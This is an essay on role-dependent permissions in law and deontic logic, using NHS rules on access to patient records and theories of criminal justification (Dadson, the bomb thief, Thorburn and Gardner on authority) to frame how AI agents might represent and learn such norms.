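# Role-Dependent Permissions in Law, Logic and AI Agents

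## What it means for a permission to depend on a role

A role-dependent norm is a rule that permits or forbids a type of act depending on the role in which a person acts, such as judge, nurse or system administrator. A surgeon may cut a patient open, a police officer with a warrant may search a stranger's house, and a lawyer may refuse to tell a court what a client said in confidence. People outside those roles mostly may not do these things. Lawyers and philosophers have long studied such norms, the philosophers partly through deontic logic, the formal study of what agents must and may do. Computer scientists have a newer reason to care about them, since companies now give AI systems work once done by people in particular jobs.

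A hospital doctor treating a woman for pneumonia may open her medical record to check for allergies, and a clerk may open it to arrange her discharge. A doctor from another ward who has heard that her case is odd and is curious about it may not. Nor may the treating doctor look up a neighbour who is in the same hospital under someone else's care, even if she is worried about him. All three people have a working login, and what they do at the keyboard is much the same in each case.

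The rules in England work roughly this way. In July 2026, after press reports of staff looking at records without authorisation, NHS England issued new guidance, which its chief executive announced to hospital trusts in *Preventing unlawful access to patient records*. Under *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for health and care professionals*, anyone who opens a record must have a clear work purpose and need the record for it, and should use no more information than that purpose reasonably requires. Access should also fit what the patient would expect and follow the organisation's own procedures.

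The four cases differ in several ways that people usually don't distinguish when they talk about "having access". A role is distinct from the person who holds it: the treating doctor is the same person all day, but she is the pneumonia patient's doctor, not her neighbour's. Permission can depend on purpose too. The doctor from the other ward broke the rules by opening a record out of curiosity, but could lawfully open the same record for a clinical audit. It also depends on the act. NHS England gives the example of a clinician who lawfully opened a record during treatment, then altered it without authorisation to escape scrutiny of a decision.

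The clerk's case is about scope, meaning the persons, acts, targets, times and purposes that a permission covers. Clerical staff may use the information they need to book appointments or find a bed, but they may not browse clinical detail while doing so. Every such permission also depends on somebody with authority, meaning the standing to decide the matter in question. A hospital can put a doctor in charge of a patient, but it cannot always decide on its own that its staff may use records for a national audit without the patients' consent. That decision may need a government minister's approval.

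A good motive does not give someone a permission that depends on a role they lack. The Royal College of Nursing acknowledges that nurses may worry about patients they know as friends or neighbours, but tells them that this worry is not a legitimate reason to look at their records. *Doctor suspended for accessing a non-patient's records* (2022), from the Medical Board of Australia, reports that a tribunal found serious misconduct by a general practitioner, Colin Rattray-Wood. He had opened the records of a vulnerable woman who was not his patient, to protect her from suspected elder abuse. He received a three-month suspension, although the tribunal stressed that his motive had made the decision difficult.

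### Duty, permission and power

The standard vocabulary for analyzing such cases comes from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, Hohfeld (1913) complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations and drew false conclusions as a result. Three of the relations he distinguished are enough to analyze the hospital example.

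A duty requires someone to do or not do something, and it corresponds to someone else's claim. For example, each stranger's duty to the patient to stay out of her record corresponds to her claim that the stranger stay out.

A person has permission to do something exactly when he or she has no duty not to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) defines what Hohfeld called a "privilege" this way. "Permission" is the safer term because lawyers also use "privilege" for the confidentiality of what a client tells a lawyer. The treating doctor's permission to read is just the absence of a duty to keep out. The doctor can also have a duty to read, and presumably does when about to prescribe penicillin. Hohfeld's example was a landowner who has contracted to walk onto his own land, and so both may and must do it. A permission also does not by itself oblige anyone to help.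 Hohfeld imagined the owners of a shrimp salad telling a guest he may eat it if he can, without promising not to hold on to the dish. The guest wrongs nobody by eating the salad, but the owners do not wrong him if they keep hold of it.

A power is the ability to change, by a decision, one's own or others' duties and permissions. A captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck creates a duty. A patient who consents to a researcher reading her record removes the researcher's duty not to read it. Her power to consent differs from the doctor's permission to read the record, because the doctor's reading changes nobody's duties, while her consent changes the researcher's even if no one ever opens the file.

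Hohfeld's scheme helps to explain why one person's consent may not be enough to permit an act. Suppose a friend asks a nurse to look at the friend's test results and give an opinion. NHS England forbids the nurse to use staff access for this, even with the friend's permission, unless it is part of an authorised work role. In Hohfeld's scheme, each duty is owed by one person to another. In another of his salad examples, a man who has contracted with one person never to eat his own salad owes that person a duty not to eat it, but owes no such duty to anyone else. On the same reasoning, the friend can release the nurse from a duty owed to the friend, but not from duties owed to the hospital or to other people whose confidences the record may contain.

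Consent can also fail outright. In *Normative Powers, Agency, and Time*, Laitinen adopts three familiar conditions from the philosopher Kent Hurtig: the person consenting must be competent, know the relevant facts and act voluntarily. Laitinen adds that the matter must be one that consent can license, and that the person must not exceed his or her own authority. Hurtig argued that consent never changes what the other party ought to do on balance. His example is a painful, expensive and ugly facial tattoo. Someone who knows all that and agrees anyway, he argued, is too irrational for the agreement to count. Laitinen disagrees, and answers with an attractive tattoo that would do its wearer good. The artist ought not to tattoo an unwilling person but may tattoo a willing one, so here consent does change what the artist ought to do on balance. This reply seems right. Consent removes one strong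 reason against the act, but whether the act is then a good idea depends on everything else.

Hohfeld also warned that "power" can mean either a legal ability or plain physical capacity, a distinction that matters for machines as well as for clerks. A login is power in the second sense. Many hospital systems have "break-glass" controls. NHS England's information governance (IG) guidance, *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for IG professionals*, describes these as extra checks on opening an unusually sensitive record, or one that the user would not normally open. Commonly, a pop-up asks the user for a reason. Typing a reason may open the file, but the reason may not be a good one, and the hospital should review the access afterwards.

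Hohfeld also warned against confusing operative facts, which change what people must or may do, with evidential facts, which only let us infer operative facts. For example, NHS England suggests that monitoring software flag any employee who opens the record of someone living close by. Living nearby is evidence of a private motive, but it does not make the access wrong. A doctor could freely read her neighbour's record if he were under her care.

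### Roles, persons and everyone else

A role is a position that an institution or practice defines and that different people can hold. Moreau, in *Morality and Role Obligations*, counts as an institution any set of practices or customs that puts people in publicly recognised positions and so lets them stand in certain relationships. This includes families and the customs of hosts and guests, as well as armies and courts. Positions are more explicit in large organisations. Collins, in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, describes an organisation's structure as a collection of roles, which are jobs or tasks, joined mostly by lines of reporting and delegation; more than one person can occupy each role. The relationships Moreau mentions are important in the hospital example. Both physicians are doctors, but only one is the treating doctor of the woman with pneumonia, because "treating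 doctor" is a role towards a particular patient.

*External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (Simmons, 2012) quotes Michael Hardimon's definition of a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role, with its content fixed by the role's function and its force coming from the role. The definition adapts well to permissions. With "permission" in place of "requirement", it explains why purpose appears so often in the rules about records. The treating doctor may read the patient's record because the role's function is to treat people, and checking on a neighbour is not part of that function.

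Von Wright (1963), in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of the book *Norm and Action*, calls a norm "particular" as to its subject when it is for one specified individual and "general" when it is for all people or all who fit a description. One of his examples is a rule that children under twelve must not work the lift. A role is a description of this sort. If a hospital permits Dr Chen, by name, to read a patient's file, her replacement does not get that permission. If the hospital instead permits the treating doctor to read it, the permission passes to whoever takes over the patient.

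Other norms only seem to depend on a role. Moreau observes that when a fire starts in a library, a person there has an obligation to help others get out if this carries no risk of serious injury. A teacher may think of this as helping her students, but she would have the same obligation to strangers, so it does not come from her role. Permissions can work this way too, as in Hohfeld's example of self-defence, where an assault immediately gives the victim permission to use enough force to repel it, whoever the victim is. (Criminal lawyers class self-defence as a justification, which makes the act permitted, rather than an excuse, which only spares the actor blame.) A permission does not depend on the particular person if someone else in the same position would also have it, and it does not depend on the role either if someone with no position at all would have it in the same circumstances.

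A role-dependent norm treats like cases alike, provided that the description of each case includes the role, even though it can seem unfair that two people do the same thing and only one does wrong. "The treating doctor may read the record" amounts to "anyone who is treating the patient and needs the record for her care may read it", and this rule is the same for everybody. Von Wright considered rewriting norms in this way, with British citizens as his example. He accepted that it could be done but preferred to keep conditions about who the subject is separate from conditions such as "if it starts raining".

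Laitinen gives the more general principle that two cases cannot differ in what is permitted without differing in some other fact, because in an exact copy of the world the same people would have the same reasons to act. That other fact may lie in the past. Two neighbours may stand before identical wilting flowers, but only one of them promised to water them. Likewise, the two doctors may look alike at their keyboards but have been assigned different patients this morning.

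Consistency is a weak test, though, because it does not show whether an institution has defined its roles justly. A hospital that let only its male doctors read records would also apply one rule to everyone. Laitinen and Moreau both insist that people do not always have good moral reason to do what an institution demands.

Von Wright also listed the parts of a norm that someone issues: its character (must, may or must not), its content, its condition of application, the authority who gives it, the subject it is for, and the occasion. Purpose is not on the list, so it would have to be expressed through the content or the condition. The deontic logic he went on to build covers only the first three parts. This is a bigger problem for role-dependent norms, because much of the difference between the four cases lies in the authority and the subject.

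### Language models, agents and the missing table

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text, one fragment at a time, by computing which fragments are likely to come next. Its developers train it rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the program's parameters, often billions of numbers, until its output fits a very large body of example text. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training, often on selected examples, such as an assistant answering politely or refusing to help with a crime.

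The trained model also responds to written instructions. A company that builds a product on it usually puts a system prompt before the conversation. In that prompt, the company might tell the model that it works for a hospital records office and should give test results only to treating staff. An agent here is a language model that other software has connected to tools. The model writes a request, such as a search of the patient database, and the software runs it and returns the result as text. The model then writes its next request, and so on until it finishes the task.

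The model contains no table of roles and permitted acts that an engineer could open and correct, though the software around it can. Hospitals already use role-based access control, which limits what each login can open according to the user's job. Such a table determines what an agent can reach, but an agent working under the treating doctor's login might well be able to reach the neighbour's record too.

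A complete table is also impossible. Von Wright argued that one cannot list all possible acts, because new kinds of act appear as skills and institutions change. He therefore distinguished weak permission, where nobody has forbidden the act, from strong permission, where the authority has dealt with the act and allowed it. A system needs a default for acts that nobody has dealt with. The default "whatever is not forbidden is permitted" is consistent, but "whatever is not permitted is forbidden" can contradict itself, because it forbids both doing a thing and leaving it undone when nobody has permitted either. A narrower default avoids the contradiction because it forbids only unpermitted actions, not omissions. But an agent that follows it must refuse every harmless and useful act that its designers did not foresee.

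A model that learns a permission from examples may tie it to the wrong fact. Suppose the fine-tuning examples show an assistant giving test results to treating doctors and refusing strangers, and every doctor but no stranger writes in clinical shorthand. The examples fit both the rule that treating doctors may have the results and the rule that anyone who writes in clinical shorthand may have them. In Hohfeld's terms, the model may have mistaken an evidential fact (the shorthand) for the operative one (being a treating doctor). Written instructions rule out some interpretations but leave others open. For example, permission for "treating staff" does not settle whether a physiotherapist who comes on Tuesdays counts.

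People learn these norms from much the same mixture, and they also find rules hard to apply without cases. *Doctors given new guidance on how to lawfully access health records* (Pye, 2026) reports that, after the English guidance came out in July 2026, the British Medical Association asked for clarification of when doctors may properly look up someone's records. The August version gave examples of lawful as well as unlawful access.

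Role-dependent permissions raise two questions for AI agents. The representation question is what a statement of such a norm must contain, and what kind of rule or logic must express it, to give the right answer for the treating doctor, the curious colleague, the clerk and the neighbour. The learning question is how a system can learn the right rule when it has only examples and instructions, and more than one rule fits them.

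## How criminal law permits an act it forbids

Criminal law has long faced the representation question, because it forbids wounding people, taking their things and locking them up, but also has to state when a police officer or a person under attack may do so. Lawyers usually ask first whether the act fits the definition of an offence, then whether a justification permitted it in the circumstances and, if not, whether an excuse should still spare the actor from punishment.

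Schopp (1993), in *Justification Defenses And Just Convictions*, imagines a robber, Spike, who attacks Mother Beneficence with a tyre iron to steal the alms she has collected. She kicks him in the shins, and a passer-by, Dudley, punches him in the nose and holds him until the police arrive. Mother Beneficence and Dudley have both purposely injured another person, which is assault under the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have drawn on. But she was defending herself and Dudley was defending her, so both have a justification and neither needs an excuse. A man who kicked a harmless stranger because of a delusion would need an excuse. The circumstances did not justify his kick, but his disorder may mean that he should not be held responsible for it.

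An act that fits no offence needs neither a justification nor an excuse. The encyclopedia entry *Justification* gives the example of killing a fly. According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, George Fletcher, an American scholar who took the three-step structure from German theory, counts an act as wrongdoing only if it fits an offence and lacks a justification. An excused act is still wrongdoing, but we cannot attribute it to the actor.

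### What turns on the difference

A defendant with a complete defence escapes punishment, whether the defence is a justification or an excuse. Fletcher argued that the difference still matters to other people, who may help with a justified act but may not resist it or interfere. If Mother Beneficence justifiably uses force against Spike, a robber, Dudley may help her and Spike may not hit back. If she had mistaken an innocent man for a robber, Fletcher would only excuse her, and the man could defend himself. Fletcher concluded that at most one side in a violent fight can have a justification.

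When a court accepts a defence of justification, people learn that they may do the same in the same circumstances, but when it accepts an excuse, they learn only that this defendant should not be punished. If the permission depends on a role, "the same circumstances" must include the role.

Fletcher held that a justified act is the right act, but Schopp reports that critics think it may be merely tolerable. In many places, for example, a person may kill an attacker at home without first trying to retreat, even if retreating would be morally better. The ban on resisting justified acts may also be too simple. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Hosein argues that civilians in the path of a justified bombing may not stop the bomber. He thinks they may still deflect the debris with a shield, even if doing so brings down the plane after the bomb has dropped.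 If he is right, a justification protects the act from interference without fully protecting the actor from harm.

### Harm prevented or reasons acted on

The American scholar Paul Robinson argued in *A Theory of Justification* (1975) that punishment makes sense only where there is harm, so an act that is beneficial, or at least not harmful, should not concern the criminal law. As Thorburn (2008) explains in *Justifications, Powers, and Authority*, Robinson also holds that each offence bans a whole class of acts because acts of that class tend to cause more harm than they prevent. Some acts in the class will still prevent more harm than they cause. Robinson counts these as doing no harm on balance, so the law should permit them. Since the actor's thoughts do not change the balance, they do not affect whether the act was justified.

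Robinson calls this a "deeds" theory and the rival view a "reasons" theory. He adds in *Competing Theories of Justification* (1996) that a deeds theory lets the law tell people more clearly what they may do.

John Gardner, a legal philosopher at Oxford, developed Fletcher's view into the fullest theory of justification based on reasons. In *Justifications and Reasons*, he distinguishes guiding reasons, which count for or against an act whether or not anyone notices them, from explanatory reasons, the ones a person acts on. An act needs a justification only if there is a reason against it. The justification defeats that reason but does not cancel it, so even a justified killing may be cause for regret.

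A criminal prohibition adds a reason against an act and also bars people from acting on the reasons in favour of it, so a thief cannot plead that he needed the money more than the owner did. On Gardner's account, a justification lifts this bar for a few specified reasons, such as self-defence or the prevention of crime. He calls it a "cancelling permission", but it cancels only the bar on acting for those reasons, and the original reasons against the act remain.

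His last premise is the principle of rationality that one should always act for at least one undefeated reason. People who do so are more likely to do what they ought to do. He argues that a justification therefore has two parts: a permitted reason must actually have applied and prevailed, and the actor must have acted on it.

To be justified, a person need not act for every reason that supports the act. In *Justifications and Reasons: Brief Restatement*, Gardner gives the example of someone who mows the lawn just because it is a nice day, without considering that the grass is long or that he needs the exercise. That one good reason is enough if the reasons for mowing outweigh the reasons against. But mowing at daybreak to annoy the neighbours, in the mistaken belief that they deserve it, is not justified even if there are good reasons to mow at that hour.

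The last step in Gardner's argument seems the most open to doubt. Robinson could agree that people who act on good reasons do the right thing more often, but still hold that someone who acted on a bad reason did the right thing this time. They disagree partly about whether calling an act justified is a judgment of the act or of the person's decision to do it.

### The bomb thief and the constable

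One Friday in June 1997, Motti Ashkenazi, a drug addict with a criminal record, took an unattended bag from a crowded beach in Tel Aviv. According to JTA's *Beach terror attack averted after thief finds bomb in bag*, the bag had been lying near a group of children. He carried it to the stairwell of a nearby apartment building to see what was inside, found a cookie container with wires coming out of it, and called the police. They defused several pounds of explosives packed with nails and considered giving him a certificate of merit.

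Robinson (1997) discussed the case in *The Bomb Thief and the Theory of Justification*. On his theory the theft was justified, because the deaths it prevented far outweigh the loss of a bag. On Gardner's theory it was not justified, because the danger to the children was an excellent reason to take the bag but was not Ashkenazi's reason. The actual case is slightly less clear-cut than the philosophers' version, because moving a bomb from a beach to a stairwell does not make it safe. The phone call averted the disaster, and Ashkenazi made it knowingly and for a good reason, so Robinson has to credit the theft with the benefits of the later call.

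*R v Dadson* (1850) is the standard English case. Dadson, a constable guarding a wood, shot and wounded Waters, who was running off with stolen timber. The law then allowed an officer to shoot an escaping felon if there was no other way to arrest him. Stealing wood was a felony only for someone with earlier convictions. Waters had such convictions, but the court held that the shooting was unjustified because Dadson did not know about them.

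Gardner agrees with the court, because the felony was the guiding reason and Dadson could not have acted on a fact he did not know. Gardner adds that knowledge alone would not have been enough, since an officer might know that a man is a felon and shoot him out of spite. If we take the felony rule as given, a deeds theory favours Dadson, because the fact that permitted the shot existed. Robinson's balance of harms might not favour him, because shooting a man looks like a greater harm than losing some timber, regardless of the man's record.

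This dispute matters less in practice than one might expect. Westen (2018), in *Unwitting Justification*, discusses Jill, who shoots Earl dead because she dislikes his nose, unaware that he is about to murder someone and that only her shot can stop him. Westen argues that even if the killing is justified, Jill is guilty of attempted murder, because she tried to kill a man without knowing of any justification. Robinson also accepts liability for attempt. The two sides therefore disagree about whether to convict people like Jill of the completed crime, which usually carries a heavier sentence. Westen sides with Robinson. Westen also doubts that anyone can document a real case apart from, perhaps, *Dadson*, but Ashkenazi's case seems to come close.

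Robinson and Darley (1998), in *Testing Competing Theories of Justification*, found experimentally that lay people's intuitions are consistent with the deeds theory but not with the reasons theory. That matters if the law is supposed to match what people expect of it, but it does not show that those intuitions are right. Neither theory describes existing law very well. Thorburn cites Mitchell Berman's observation that courts do not treat civil disobedience as justified even when it is morally permissible.

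### The choice of evils

Under the general rule on choosing between evils in section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, conduct is justified if the actor believes it is necessary to avoid a harm, and that harm is greater than the one the offence is meant to prevent. A hiker caught in a blizzard may therefore break into a locked cabin. The hiker only has to believe that breaking in is necessary, but whether a life matters more than a door does not depend on the hiker's belief. The rule does not apply where there is already a specific legal provision for the situation, or where the legislature plainly meant to exclude the defence.

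The comparison of harms resembles Robinson's theory, but the word "believes" poses a problem for it. Ashkenazi knew of no bomb when he took the bag, so he cannot have believed that taking it was necessary to stop one. Robinson answers, as Schopp reports, that the drafters wrote the Code's justifications in terms of belief so that they would cover people who are mistaken, and did not mean to exclude people who are unaware.

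Thorburn notes that under the Code, an actor who was reckless or negligent in judging that an act was necessary loses the defence against a charge for which recklessness or negligence is enough. A hiker who carelessly misread the weather could still use the defence against a charge that requires intention.

### The wrong person, arrested on good evidence

Suppose two reliable witnesses identify a woman as a thief, and an officer finds the stolen goods in her bag and arrests her. But someone else had put the goods there. Common-law courts call this arrest justified because the officer had reasonable grounds for it. An officer has to act on the evidence available at the time and cannot wait for a trial to establish guilt.

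Robinson, Fletcher and Gardner all require the actor to be correct, for different reasons. For Robinson, the officer has only an excuse because the arrest harmed an innocent woman and prevented nothing. Fletcher wants to avoid fights in which both sides are justified. X may reasonably but wrongly think that Y is attacking him and strike first, and Y may then reasonably take X for an aggressor. If reasonable belief were enough, both would be justified and the police would have no right to separate them. Gardner requires the reason that guides the actor to exist, and the officer's reason did not. The officer was justified in believing that the arrest was justified, which gives him an excuse.

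This conclusion is hard to accept for arrests. As Thorburn points out, it would greatly change the law, and he quotes Kent Greenawalt's remark that nobody he knows of thinks police in this position are merely excused. It also has an ugly consequence on Fletcher's own view of resistance, since the woman could fight the officer and bystanders could help her. (Thorburn's own solution is that the law gives certain people the power to decide whether an act is justified, and that courts should ask only whether they decided properly.)

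Gardner has a possible reply for arrests. He notes that English legislation in force in the 1990s made an arrest lawful if the officer reasonably suspected an offence. If reasonable suspicion is the legal reason for an arrest, the officer was wrong about the woman's guilt but right that the reason existed. In Hohfeld's terms, the statute turns evidence of guilt, normally an evidential fact, into an operative one. The reply works only where suspicion is the legal condition. The same legislation also made some arrests lawful without reasonable suspicion if the person turned out to have committed an offence.

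### Does justification come before excuse?

Gardner's account explains excuse in terms of justification: an excused person acts without justification, but on a belief, fear or anger that is justified. Edwards (2025), in *Justification as Excuse Plus*, argues that justification may instead need to be explained in terms of excuse. On the view he explores, which Gardner later accepted, an act is justified only if there is an undefeated reason for it and the actor would have had an excuse if that reason had been missing.

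In one of Edwards's examples, a doctor operates on a patient's eyes to improve his sight. The patient has consented, but the doctor does not believe that he has. She meets Gardner's original test, because improving his sight is a good reason to operate and his consent removes the objection to acting on that reason. On the revised view she has no justification, because she would have had no excuse if the patient had refused.

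Edwards also borrows a case from Andrew Simester, in which an attacker is about to shove D aside to stab T, who is standing behind D. D knows nothing about T and kills the attacker just to avoid a minor injury. Avoiding the injury is one of the reasons for stopping the attacker, and together those reasons defeat the reasons against killing him, so D is justified on Gardner's original test. The same leniency made the lawn-mowing case easy, but it seems plainly wrong for a killing.

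Edwards's argument depends on the premise, which he does not try to prove, that courts should acquit people with these defences because they are not at fault. Fault depends on how someone reasoned from the beliefs and evidence they had, while luck can determine whether a good reason actually applied. If courts follow this view, the verdict depends only on whether the defendant meets the conditions for an excuse.

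The facts would still affect what other people may do. Edwards argues that a bystander who knew that D's shot would save T could not lawfully use force to prevent it, even though D would be guilty, because the reasons for the shot are also reasons against stopping it. Robinson (2011), in *Objective Versus Subjective Justification*, claims that an advantage of his own theory is that it correctly treats those who resist or assist the actor. It seems possible to accept much of both positions by letting the facts determine what bystanders may do and the actor's reasoning determine the verdict.

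### Exceptions and overriding permissions

There are two ways to allow an act that a general rule seems to forbid. The rule can contain an exception, so that it never covers the act, or it can stay in force while a separate permission overrides it.

Gardner contrasts *Dadson* with *R v Deller* (1952). Deller persuaded someone to buy his car by saying that nobody else had a claim on it. He thought he was lying, but the finance agreement he had in mind was probably void, so what he said was true. The offence required a false statement, so the court quashed his conviction. Dadson's act did fit the offence he was charged with, so he needed a separate permission, and whether he had one depended on what he knew.

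Whether self-defence is a separate defence or part of the definition of murder also affects how the law treats mistakes. In many jurisdictions, a person who kills in the honest but unreasonable belief that he must defend himself is guilty of murder. Thorburn points out that if "not in self-defence" were part of the definition of murder, this killer would be acquitted, because he would lack the mental state the offence requires. Gardner thinks English courts have in effect rewritten self-defence in this way, and calls the result absurd.

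Robinson's theory tends to turn every justification into an exception. Gardner admits that no general test shows which of the two a given provision is, and that legal systems may decide differently. A hospital has the same choice. It can define "unauthorised access" so that an emergency doctor's access never counts as unauthorised, or it can forbid her access but let an emergency override the ban if that is why she opened the record. Both rules allow her to open an unconscious patient's record to save him. They can differ if she opens it out of curiosity and only afterwards learns that there was an emergency. A list of ordinary cases with the right answers would therefore not show which rule the hospital meant.

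## Why holding the role is not enough

As Thorburn points out, the criminal law permits many acts only when certain people do them. But George Fletcher thought that anyone may do what is justified, and wrote in 1978 that if an act is objectively right, "anyone is licensed to do it". This is true of defending other people. Dudley, for example, could punch Spike because any passer-by could have.

The Model Penal Code has several justifications that only some people can use. Section 3.03 covers people who carry out a public duty, such as an officer enforcing a court's order. Section 3.07 covers force used to make an arrest, and it allows deadly force only to peace officers and people helping them. Section 3.08 covers people with special responsibility for the care, discipline or safety of others, including parents, teachers, doctors and those in charge of a ship's safety. Each permission is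 limited to a purpose. For example, a parent may use force for the child's welfare, and a teacher may use it to keep reasonable discipline. A doctor normally needs consent, but may treat a patient in an emergency if nobody competent to consent is available and a reasonable person concerned for the patient would agree.

Other permissions are open to everyone but wider for people in a certain role. Under section 24 of England's Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a constable may arrest someone without a warrant on reasonable suspicion of any offence, if the arrest is necessary for one of several listed reasons. Under section 24A, anyone else may make such an arrest only for an indictable offence (one that a Crown Court jury can try), and only if it is not reasonably practicable for a constable to make it instead. They must also have reasonable grounds to think the arrest is necessary to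 prevent injury or damage to property, or to stop the suspect making off.

If a private person arrests someone for a past offence, the offence must also have really happened. Suppose a shop miscounts its stock, and the evidence points to a customer who came in the day before. A constable could lawfully arrest the customer for the supposed theft, but another shopper could not. In *Justifying Public Justice* (2021), a doctoral thesis on who should enforce the criminal law, Yusari Khaliliyeh notes that a private person who makes a lawful arrest may not then search the suspect. English, Spanish and Chilean law all leave such searches to the police.

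Fletcher could reply that anyone who is a police officer with a warrant may search a house, just as anyone who is treating a patient may read her record. Such a rule applies to everybody, but it no longer means that if an act is justified, anyone may do it.

### Merit, role and decision

Kent Greenawalt had already observed in 1984 that some justifications depend on the actor's social role. Thorburn argues that the role is not enough either. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

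1. A good act done for a good reason is not justified if it belongs to a role that the actor lacks.
2. A good act by someone in the right role is still not justified unless the right decision-maker has decided that it may be done.
3. The same is true when one person both decides and acts, as in an arrest without a warrant or in self-defence.
4. Every justification therefore depends on somebody's use of a legal power, in Hohfeld's sense.

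His example of people without the role is the Minutemen, self-appointed patrols on the United States border. A Minuteman who detains someone exactly as a border officer would may still be committing a crime.

To show that the role is not enough, he imagines a prison officer who punishes an offender before the court has passed sentence. Punishing offenders is part of her job, and she may impose the exact punishment the court later orders, but the law would still treat her as a vigilante. Similarly, suppose a police officer has good evidence that a house contains stolen goods, and a justice of the peace would have granted a warrant. If the officer searches without applying for one, the search is generally unlawful, even though searching is part of the job and the officer had good grounds.

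These cases are hard to explain with theories that justify an act by comparing harms or reasons. The search does the same harm and recovers the same goods with or without a warrant, and the officer's reasons are the same too. Defenders of such a theory could reply that requiring warrants prevents harm in the long run by stopping less careful officers, but that argument supports requiring an actual decision even when the search would have done more good than harm.

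The warrant rule has exceptions. American courts have upheld many kinds of searches without a warrant, and Canadian courts allow them in emergencies and after an arrest. Thorburn explains such cases by a hierarchy of decision-makers, in which an officer may decide alone only when it is impracticable to ask someone more senior. Canadian officers can ask for a warrant by telephone, which makes it harder to say they had no time to ask.

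### Who decides

Thorburn sorts decision-makers into three groups. Private fiduciaries, such as parents, doctors and ships' captains, have power over the affairs of particular people and must use it in those people's interests. Public officials, such as judges and police officers, can decide about anyone in their jurisdiction. Ordinary citizens can decide only when the matter is urgent and no official is available.

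The decision is easiest to see when one person makes it and another carries it out. In a storm, a captain decides that the passengers' property must go overboard to save the ship, and the crew throw it over. When a patient cannot decide for himself, his family authorises an operation and a surgeon performs it. The crew and the surgeon have roles, but they also need someone else's decision to act.

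Some decision-makers have much more discretion than others. Senior police officers who approve a sting operation have to weigh public safety against the crimes their officers will commit. A justice of the peace has to apply set criteria, and may have to grant a warrant he thinks is morally wrong. The role also limits which reasons can justify an act. A parent may not use force on a child to teach other children a lesson, or to please grandparents who believe in harsh discipline, because neither is for the child's own good.

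Ordinary citizens are the hardest to explain, because they have no special position giving them power over others. Thorburn treats them as temporary public officials. In support, he notes that they lose the defence if they could have gone to the authorities. An Indiana court, for example, rejected the necessity defence of a boy who had taken a handgun to school because his former gang was threatening him. He could have told his parents or the police, or asked for permission to stay away.

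If someone with authority has already decided, Thorburn argues that the trial court should ask only whether that person had authority over the matter and decided reasonably on the evidence available at the time, not whether it would have decided the same way. Courts already review the decisions of government agencies and company directors in much the same way. Even Fletcher, who thought that a justification requires the actor to be correct, accepted that people can do little about a police search of their house if the warrant is properly drawn and the police keep to its terms.

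### Where courts do not defer

In *Justification under Authority*, Gardner (2010) replied to Thorburn that only some defences work this way. Under what he calls "split authority", the court has the final say on the defence but leaves part of the question to a decision somebody made earlier. Arrest fits this idea but self-defence does not, although Thorburn had called it perhaps the most important example.

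English law allows people to use necessary and proportionate force to defend themselves. The court decides whether the force met that standard, and the defender's opinion does not bind it. The defender decides only whether to defend herself and, within those limits, how much force to use. In Hohfeld's terms, she has a permission to use force but not a power to decide how much force is lawful.

Thorburn might say that a person defending herself uses a power to give herself permission, but Gardner points out that she does nothing to create that permission apart from defending herself. If the permission did not exist until she hit back, she could not take it into account when deciding whether to do so. Her choice also does not change the court's duty, which is to acquit her whether she uses reasonable force or none.

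Some acts have legal consequences without being exercises of a power. In an example Gardner borrows from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone who makes a promise and someone who imports a television may both knowingly take on a duty, the first to keep the promise and the second to pay customs charges. The promise binds partly because the person knowingly undertook it, so promising is the exercise of a power. The importer exercises no such power, because she has to pay for some other reason, such as the protection of local industry, and her knowledge only makes it fair to charge her.

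By this test, an officer who makes an arrest also exercises a power. A valid arrest imposes a duty on the suspect not to resist and on bystanders not to obstruct, and it permits the police to detain the suspect. It has these effects partly because the officer knows it will. If the officer is later tried for assault, the court gives him a wide margin of error on whether the arrest was necessary, provided he had reasonable suspicion, but it decides for itself whether he used too much force. An officer can therefore make a valid arrest and still have no defence for the force he used.

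The rules on citizen's arrest are a good counterexample to Thorburn's view that a reasonable belief is enough for a justification. A citizen who arrests someone for a past offence must be right that the offence took place. As Gardner says, this requirement makes the decision to arrest risky but not impossible.

He also rejects the idea that citizens act as temporary officials. He argues that in the common law, the powers of ordinary people are basic and the constable's wider powers are added to them. However, Section 24A partly supports Thorburn, since it requires citizens to leave an arrest to a constable whenever that is reasonably practicable. Both may be right, because where a power comes from does not determine who should use it when two people could.

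Gardner's objection about self-defence seems right. Thorburn's account works best for permissions that depend on a role, such as a police officer's permission to search. Fletcher's claim works best for self-defence, which is open to anyone and doesn't depend on anyone's decision. Citizen's arrest falls in between, because anyone can make one but doing so still means exercising a power.

### The dispute over consent

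Thorburn argues that consent is not a justification, because people who consent use a power over their own affairs, whereas a justification always involves power over someone else's. He adds that consent usually means there was no offence to justify. For example, someone who accepts a gift has not committed theft.

Gardner thinks the effect of consent depends on the offence. He agrees that consensual sex is not rape at all, rather than a justified rape. But he notes that courts often still treat a consensual assault as an assault, though sometimes a justified one. He therefore regards consent as perhaps the clearest example of split authority. When a rugby player consents to a scrum, a court may ask whether the consent was valid, for instance whether anyone obtained it by threats or deceit. It may also ask whether the consent covered what happened, since a player who agrees to be pushed has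 not thereby agreed to be punched. But it does not ask whether the push was otherwise a good idea.

The classification matters when someone acts without knowing of the consent, as the eye surgeon does in Edwards's example. If consent removes the offence, she has committed none. If it merely justifies the offence, it protects her only if she relied on it, and otherwise she may be guilty of assault.

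### Why officials hold most of these permissions

Much of what the police and courts do would be criminal if anyone else did it. Thorburn quotes a list by the legal scholar Markus Dubber in which wiretapping looks like eavesdropping, a drug bust like possession of narcotics, and imprisonment like false imprisonment. The law could have given private people more of these permissions. Yusari Khaliliyeh asks why it gives most of them to officials and compares two kinds of answer.

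Those he calls statists say that criminal justice achieves something valuable that, even in principle, only officials can achieve. On one such view, a political community must call its own wrongdoers to account to stay true to its values. He gives the example of a university researcher who has rigged an experiment. She could confess to her partner, but only her colleagues can call her to account as fellow members of the university. Similarly, only officials can call an offender to account in the name of the whole community. Statists add that only those who can achieve this value should have the power to punish, so private people should not have it.

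Yusari Khaliliyeh rejects that last premise. Criminal law also prevents crime, which anyone could in principle do, and he denies that calling people to account always takes priority over prevention. In his own view, which he calls instrumentalism, officials should hold most of these powers because that arrangement does more good with fewer drawbacks.

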